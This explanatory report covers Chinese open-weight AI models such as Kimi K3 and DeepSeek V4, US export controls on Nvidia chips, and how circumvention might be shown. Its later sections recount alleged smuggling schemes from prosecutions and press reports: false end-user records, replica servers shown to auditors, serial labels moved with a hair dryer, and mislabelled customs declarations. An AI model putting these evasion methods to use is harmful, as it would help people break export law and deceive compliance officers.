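# Chinese open-weight AI models and US chip export controls, and how circumvention could be shown

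## Chips, training compute and open weights

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Washington justifies the restrictions by citing the military uses of advanced AI, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. Chinese companies have continued to release strong AI models, many of which anyone can download. Officials, journalists and researchers say that some of these models were developed using chips that Washington meant to keep from Chinese companies.

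Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest American models of the time, in one evaluator's web programming tests. That summer Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. On 12 November, Will DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that the published files of K3 and five other Chinese models contain numerical patterns matching Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and DePue knew of no reported licence.

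To conclude that Moonshot broke American law, one would have to show four things: that K3 is capable, that making it took a great deal of computing, that the computing came from chips that need a licence, and that somebody broke a rule in force at the time. A test score is evidence about the first claim but provides hardly any about the last two. DePue's patterns are evidence about the third, but DePue says explicitly that they don't establish where the chips were, how the labs got to use them or whether anyone violated export controls. Before the rules tightened in November 2026, a customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times.

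### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a probability for every possible next token. The calculation combines the input with a huge set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The same calculation with different weights produces different text, so the weights contain whatever a lab has achieved in training.

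Training searches for good values for the model's weights, starting from pseudorandom ones. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, trained its largest model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Those figures imply at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

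This first and longest phase is pretraining, and it produces a model that continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training comes next. DeepSeek made a separate specialist for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It trained each specialist first on high-quality examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the training program uses the scores to decide which to encourage. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the same two phases for an earlier Moonshot model, which was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then post-trained with artificially generated examples of multi-step tasks and practice in real and simulated environments.

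Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and "training compute" is the total number of FLOP used in a training run. Pretraining V4-Pro took just under 10²⁵ FLOP by the standard estimate, which is based only on the number of weights in use and the number of tokens.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it needs far less hardware, because the weights no longer change and the computer handles a few requests where training handled trillions of tokens. The smaller sibling of V4-Pro, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters. The engineers behind *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) downloaded it and ran it on a single server with four accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. For the training of the same model DePue estimates 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips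 working for six to eight weeks, with a plausible range of 250 to 4,500. (A company with millions of users does need a great many chips for inference too, so a shortage hurts there as well.)

### Why training takes thousands of chips

The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. Drawing these scenes and training AI models both require doing the same simple arithmetic on huge quantities of numbers at once, which a GPU does much faster than an ordinary processor.

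Even so, a single Blackwell GPU would need more than three centuries to train V4-Pro, based on DePue's best estimate that the training used 2,000 to 2,500 of them over two to three months.

Each round of adjustment starts from the weights the previous round produced, so the 350,000 rounds have to happen one after another, and a lab can't give each chip its own text and collect the results at the end. If the run lasted two to three months, each round took 15 to 22 seconds on average. The lab therefore has to split the work within each round, with some chips processing different parts of the batch and others holding different parts of the model. The model would not fit on one chip anyway, because DeepSeek's method requires the computer to store most of the weights and, for each one, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections.

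All these chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves processors idle. The design of the newest models increases this traffic. K3 and V4-Pro are both "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but each token has to travel to the chips that hold the right "experts" and back again, layer after layer. DeepSeek's engineers calculated how fast the links must be for these transfers to finish during the computation, so that they cause no delay. In V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performed 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need a link of about 160 gigabytes per second, roughly 1,300 times the speed of a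 one-gigabit home connection.

A training cluster consists of many servers, each with several GPUs, wired together closely enough to work on one job. In the Dutch supercomputer Snellius, which researchers used for *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), each server holds four Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips within a server, and a network called InfiniBand connects the servers.

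The two Nvidia chip generations that matter most here are Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper, the older one, includes the H100, the H200 and the H800, a version with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for sale in China. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which pair Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia central processor. Rubin is newer than both. The Straits Times describes Blackwell and Rubin as barred from China, while the US government loosened its restrictions on the H200 in 2026.

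### The theory behind the controls

The reasoning behind the controls is that fewer advanced chips leave a Chinese lab with less training compute, which makes its models weaker or delays them.

Chip supply can determine a model's training compute and design even without export controls. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for the Korean government's "sovereign AI" programme, whose developers had 512 B200 chips for about 70 days. They calculated a fixed FLOP budget from this allotment and then chose a design to fit it, with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. With half as many chips, they would have had to train for about 140 days or use half the compute.

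That choice is why the theory predicts "weaker or later" and not simply "weaker". Total compute depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed engineers can use, and the length of the run. A lab without the fastest chips can buy more slow ones or wait longer. Wu expects Chinese companies to make up for weaker domestic chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity, but electricity is cheap in China. The Straits Times also quotes Poe Zhao, the founder of the publication Hello China Tech, as saying that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and more engineering. Labs also need chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

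The second link in the chain, from compute to capability, is weaker. More compute generally gives a better model if the methods stay the same, but methods change. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times more intelligence out of each unit of compute. This is Moonshot's figure for its own product, but an improvement even half that size would offset the loss of a fair number of chips. A lab can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

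Statements by Chinese companies are consistent with the theory that limiting access to chips delays their models. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced limits on renting chips in foreign data centres, which one analyst estimates supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) reports that Martin Lau, the president of the internet company Tencent, told investors two days later that a future generation of its model could take longer to develop, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." It also reports that the chief executive of Alibaba said the company might scale back its plans for data centres. Both executives were speaking within days of the announcement and had shareholders to prepare for bad news, and it is too early to see the effect in any model.

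The export controls can work even if Chinese models are good. The models only have to be worse, or arrive later, than they would have with free access to chips, and nobody can observe that alternative. A strong Chinese model is therefore compatible with controls that work, controls that are being circumvented, and clever engineering.

### What a lab publishes and what it keeps

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and build on it (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). People often call these models "open source", though that term implies a fuller release than most labs make.

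Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently. The accompanying summary page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the total and active parameters, the number of layers (93), the general design and the licence. Outsiders can use the model's size, together with the number of training tokens if the lab states it, to estimate training compute. They can also inspect the exact weights for traces of how the lab made them. DePue worked this way, without a leak or an informant. Nobody outside the company can do the same with a closed model.

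Labs usually keep their training data private. DeepSeek describes its more than 32 trillion tokens only as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality material, which is too vague for anyone to rebuild the collection. Labs also tend to withhold the training logs, which would show when the run took place and how many machines it used. DeepSeek's description of V4's training setup gives batch sizes, learning rates and the schedule for lengthening the texts, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the site.

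Labs sometimes disclose their training hardware. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the predecessor of V4, on 2,048 H800 chips, which is within DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500. The Korean team said it used B200s. But a lab's silence about its hardware is weak evidence of a violation, because outsiders can't tell whether the lab is hiding one or keeping its costs and capacity from competitors.

### The Chinese labs and their distance from the frontier

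Six companies come up again and again in the dispute.

| Lab | What it is | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), V4 (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026), M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Financial-technology company behind the payment service Alipay, affiliated with Alibaba | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026), Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |
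| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud-computing group | Qwen series |
| Zhipu | Beijing AI company, also known as Z.ai | GLM series, including GLM-5.3 |

The first four are the labs whose newest models match Blackwell in DePue's analysis. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba and Zhipu still match Hopper. Some companies are also more exposed to a shortage than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that giants such as Alibaba have their own data centres to fall back on, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals.

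*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the best publicly available model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The gap is larger in computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

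## What the US controls forbid and what counts as circumvention

Whether anyone broke the law in making a Chinese model depends on where particular chips went, who received them and when. The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They require a licence for certain exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. Anyone who moves a controlled chip in one of these ways without the necessary licence commits a violation, even if nobody ever uses the chip. The rules don't forbid a Chinese company to train an AI model.

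Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies American export law to them through a "foreign direct product" test, which appears in its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under this test, US regulations cover a foreign-made advanced chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS kept the test's worldwide scope when it scrapped most of the rest of the rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

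### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed in trillions by the bit length gives roughly 15,800 in both cases, so a manufacturer's choice of number format doesn't change the legal status of its chip.

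(One trap in reading data sheets is that Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. TPP counts the ordinary speed. Using the advertised one would give the H100 a TPP of about 31,700.)

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns show the result of each year's test for a shipment to China, including for chips that were not yet on sale when BIS wrote the test.

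| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link speed between chips (GB/s) | Licence under the October 2022 test? | Licence under the October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
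| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |

### From the 2022 limits to the 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the original limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and its links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting all inputs and outputs. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* also gives the 600-gigabyte figure. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before Hopper, is almost exactly at both thresholds.

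The link condition made technical sense, since slow links hold up training, but it also meant that a chip with fast arithmetic needed no licence if its links were slow enough. Nvidia gave the H800 the full arithmetic speed of the H100, more than three times the limit, and cut the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Even with the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, about 128 gigabytes per second, the total was well under the limit of 600, so the H800 needed no licence. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite the slower links.

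The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the link condition, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence however slow its links are. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

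A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the strictest tier if its "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. Without this condition, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sell them together.

BIS created a milder tier below the strictest one. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, in both cases with a density below 5.92. Sellers of these chips can notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

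Nvidia's H20 fell just outside these thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold that applies at lower TPPs. The H20 has the H100's fast links but less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed, whereas the H800 had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway. A chip can therefore become a controlled chip, meaning one that needs a US licence for export to China or to Chinese-headquartered companies, without any change in the published thresholds. Anyone judging whether a shipment was allowed needs to know its date as well as the chip's specifications.

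### Chinese companies outside China

If a licence requirement depended only on the destination, a Shenzhen company could avoid it by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips and keep them there. Chinese companies have bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to credible public reports cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule.

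Since 17 November 2023 the headquarters rule has required a licence for controlled chips destined for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go. (The legal text refers to Macau and "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong.)

In 2025 it became unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, and in drafting it BIS moved the headquarters requirement for those chips to a different section of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement had lapsed along with the section that now contained it.

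In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the headquarters rule still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not extend to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Under this interpretation, an exporter who sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary in December 2025, for example, needed a licence. The guidance also refers exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so BIS presumably thought that some had interpreted the rules differently.

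In its one concession, the guidance said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations need not stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already have, "until further notice from BIS". This does not make an unlicensed sale legal after the fact or help a company obtain more chips.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Exporters who need a licence may still be able to get one. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send chips of this class to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. On 15 January 2026, it switched to case-by-case review for some of these applications, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026).

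To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The other chip BIS names, AMD's MI325X, passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000, so Blackwell chips remain under the presumption of denial.

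The applicant also has to satisfy conditions that go well beyond the chip itself:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
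- The buyer must screen its customers, secure its site and disclose any remote users from China and seven other places, including those with a parent company there.
- The chips may not go to military users or to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need special permission, and those parties may not use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could get licenses to export up to half a million to China. It could get none for a chip made only for China, such as the H800, because it would have shipped none to American customers. The Entity List condition matters for Zhipu, one of the labs in this dispute, because the Commerce Department listed it in January 2025.

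Under the new policy, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to travel through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review. The presumption also still applies to sales to Chinese companies outside China, so Alibaba could ask for H200s in Hangzhou with some prospect of success but would face a presumed refusal for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. BIS may have wanted each licensed chip in a place and with a user it had examined in advance, but it didn't state this explicitly in its published explanation.

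BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. Outsiders cannot easily establish how many chips were then exported, because BIS does not publish individual licences and companies disclose only what they choose. American permission also does not guarantee a sale. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and that September, according to press reports, it told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A small number of H200s in China could therefore reflect American caution, Chinese policy or both.

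In 2024, an H200 (a Hopper chip) in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that somebody had broken the export rules. One found since January 2026 may have arrived with a licence, and an outsider usually can't check. A Blackwell chip in China is still much less likely to have a legal explanation.

### What the rules hold about models

For a while, US regulations controlled AI models themselves as well as hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, and exporting those weights to any country would have required a licence. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used just under 10²⁵, less than a tenth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even if DeepSeek had kept it closed.

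The rule would also have covered weights that a company produced outside the United States. If the chips used to produce the weights were subject to US regulations, the weights would have been too, provided they belonged to the new category. The rule treated a cluster of controlled chips much as the foreign direct product test treats a chip factory. Further training or compression would not have removed the weights from the new category. BIS warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train such a model carried a substantial risk of assisting an illegal export.

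Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance date was 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that same month that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed category 4E091 and most of the rest of the rule, Morrison Foerster reports.

Open weights were outside the control from the start, which follows from a much older principle. The export regulations do not apply to information and software that somebody has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting files on a website that anyone can visit is a standard way of publishing. There are exceptions, for example for some encryption software, but ordinary model weights do not fall under them. Once Moonshot has posted K3, an American who downloads it or sends a copy to a friend in Beijing therefore needs no export licence. (A licence that forbade users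 to pass the weights on would be harder to fit into this definition.)

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change the legal status of the chips used to train it. If someone smuggled the servers into China, the shipment was a violation before training began and remains one after the lab releases the model. A strong model also doesn't make the shipment illegal if the lab used the chips lawfully.

The January 2026 rule brought back a small control on weights through the licensing of chips. When the buyer of licensed chips rents them out, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer weights trained on those chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this creates a problem for open-weight labs, because a lab that rented licensed H200s from a Chinese cloud company and then posted its model would be transferring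 the weights to everyone, including undisclosed users. The text does not settle whether publication takes the weights outside the regulations or the promise binds the parties regardless, and BIS might take either position.

### Violation, lawful avoidance and substitution

"Circumvention" here means any way of getting what the controls were meant to deny, roughly the ability to build advanced AI with large amounts of computing power. Some lawyers would reserve the word for illegal conduct, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it more broadly. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that a new rule would ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" abroad, although the bureau's published position had for years been that selling computing power over the internet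 was not an export.

A violation is circumvention that breaks a rule in force at the time. Lawful avoidance means using controlled chips in a way that the rules of the time did not forbid. Substitution means reaching a similar capability without controlled chips, by using other chips, better methods or another model's outputs.

These labels apply to individual acts, and developing one model can involve several. A lab might pretrain on rented chips in Malaysia, run its reinforcement learning on H800s it bought years ago, and add examples generated by an American model. The question of whether that model is legal would then have no single answer. An act's label also depends on its date, because BIS keeps changing the rules. A government may reasonably worry about all three kinds, since a model has the same capabilities however its maker obtained the computing, but a prosecutor can act only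 on a violation.

### Six cases

A Chinese lab that bought H800s from Nvidia in the summer of 2023 and trained a model on them in 2024 avoided the controls lawfully. The H800 needed no licence when it was exported, and the later rule restricts moving chips, not keeping or using those already in China. Arguably Nvidia did the avoiding, by designing a chip to fall below the limit, and the lab simply bought a legal product. If the lab had resold the chips to a second lab in 2024, however, the second lab would probably have needed a licence, because the chips remain subject to US regulations, which also cover transfers within China.

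Suppose next that a dealer sells Blackwell servers to a Malaysian company, which ships them on to China. The shipment to China is a violation because it is a re-export without a licence. If the original sale took place in early 2026 and the buyer had no Chinese parent, the dealer needed no licence in practice, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. The dealer is still liable if it knew the servers were going to China. Since November 2026, most sales to Malaysia have needed a licence. In a case like this, people mostly dispute the facts rather than the law, above all who knew what and whether the Malaysian company was a real customer or a front.

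The most contested case is a Shenzhen firm that rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia without taking possession of them. On the usual reading, this was lawful avoidance before 19 November 2026. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the controls therefore did not bar data centres from offering such access. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the new rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind "significant but contestable".

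The headquarters rule covers chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a Malaysian operator bought a cluster to serve a single Shenzhen tenant, on a long contract and to the tenant's specifications, there would be a serious argument that the chips were for the tenant from the start. That argument is much harder to make about a cloud company that sells a few hours at a time to hundreds of customers. The conclusion that renting is lawful avoidance is therefore fairly safe for ordinary rental but weaker for a dedicated cluster. Since 19 November 2026, large-scale rental of this kind can require a licence.

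For policy purposes, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips is the plainest example of substitution, because the lab did without the chips that Washington withheld. But the training may still violate US rules. Chinese chip factories use American equipment and chip designers use American software, so the foreign direct product test can apply to a chip that never left China. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been produced in breach of US rules, and that using them anywhere in the world could itself be a violation. China's commerce ministry rejected this as an abuse of export controls. Whether the training is a violation depends on how the chips were made and on whether one accepts that American law extends so far.

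Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of an American one, is also substitution, because the lab obtains text and the chip controls cover hardware. Even category 4E091, which covered model weights, did not extend to their outputs. If the American company's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, the lab has broken a contract, and if it opened accounts under false identities, it may also have broken other laws. Neither act violates the chip controls. Part of the dispute is over how much training compute distillation saves. It saves some, but the lab still needs chips to pretrain a model good enough to learn from the outputs. A heavily distilled model may therefore involve both substitution and any of the conduct described above.

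Finally, if a Chinese company trains a model in a foreign data centre and copies the finished weights to a server in China, the copying doesn't violate any export rule on model weights, because BIS never enforced the one it wrote and has now removed it. Published weights are outside the regulations altogether. The copying is best seen as the last step of lawful avoidance, provided the chips were used lawfully abroad. If they weren't, the violation happened when somebody supplied them.

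Critics of the controls' design can fairly say that this makes the location of the chips matter rather little. The company can send a file of weights across a border in hours, then run the model at home on much weaker hardware than it needed for training. The legal conclusion would be different if the company had stolen the weights from an American lab, which is a crime under other laws, or if somebody had promised BIS, as a condition of a licence, not to transfer them.

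## Smuggling chips into China

Unlike a file of weights, a server has to be physically shipped, and it must get past the seller's compliance staff and the customs services of several countries. Smugglers therefore usually start with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China buys the servers, and someone then sends them on to China without the licence required for that shipment. This is usually called diversion. American prosecutors have described several such schemes since late 2025, in more detail than is available for most other kinds of circumvention, though much of that detail is still only alleged.

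### From the order to the delivery

The fullest official account is *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which the Department of Justice issued as a press release in March 2026. It concerns three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

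Prosecutors allege that the scheme began with a buyer that could pass for a real customer. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose clients were in China, and they had executives at a Southeast Asian company order the servers in its own name. The indictment refers to the buyer only as "Company-1". Press reports identify it as OBON, a Bangkok firm, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

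To get the orders approved inside Supermicro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records that named Company-1 as the end user. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. (Routing goods through a third country like this is known as transshipment, and it is perfectly legal for most goods.)

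As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 seemed to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The defendants also allegedly showed the auditors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels.

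If the allegations are right, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have missed the replica servers, but switching on a handful would have exposed them. Estimating how much electricity the real servers needed might also have revealed a problem. Grunewald points out that the $2.5 billion worth of servers OBON reportedly received would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

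Customs officers may be able to catch smuggled chips at the transit port. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, which gives smugglers a reason to lie about their cargo. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, which was declared as electric components. Both articles say only that the servers were going elsewhere in Asia, so the seizures are good evidence of false declarations but only suggest that the chips were bound for China.

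Investigators can use serial numbers to trace where a server ended up, but usually too late to stop the diversion. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre, and identified the chips by serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it said it didn't know how this one reached China. Gigabyte's sale may well have been lawful, but the onward shipment to Shanghai would have needed a licence.

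BIS has few investigators to follow up such leads. Its enforcement budget was about $55 million a year, while the likely profits from just three reported smuggling deals were about $140 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

### Charges and convictions

The Supermicro-linked case is one of four American prosecutions that Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, summarises.

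| Case | Chips | Value | Route | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked defendants, New York | H100, H200, B200 | $2.5 billion in servers sold to Company-1, of which at least $510 million diverted within a few weeks | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Charged March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100, H200 | $160 million exported or attempted | Bought in North Carolina, shipped overseas under false labels | Plea deal |
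| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s; agents stopped a further 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Nvidia servers | $300 million | Los Angeles, Kuala Lumpur, China | Charged October 2026 |

The Hao Global case is the best established of the four because it ended in a plea deal. The company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought the chips from an American supplier and sent them abroad labeled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Even in this case, the headline value of $160 million overstates what arrived, because it includes attempted exports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling through 2025, uses the plea deal to count 1,776 H100s as having reached China. Those would be worth about $44 million at around $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's entries for other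 cases.

Dennis adds the four cases up to roughly $974 million. That total combines the value of servers, the value of chips that people shipped or tried to ship, and, in the Florida case, the money transferred, so the figures are better read separately.

The table lists the other three cases as charges. In the Supermicro-linked case, police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang was still a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the three men had deceived the company, and Liaw has left the board. Grunewald reports that in Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

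### Megaspeed

The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That was generally legal at the time, unless Megaspeed itself counted as Chinese.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, Megaspeed's purchases since November 2023 would have fallen under the headquarters rule.

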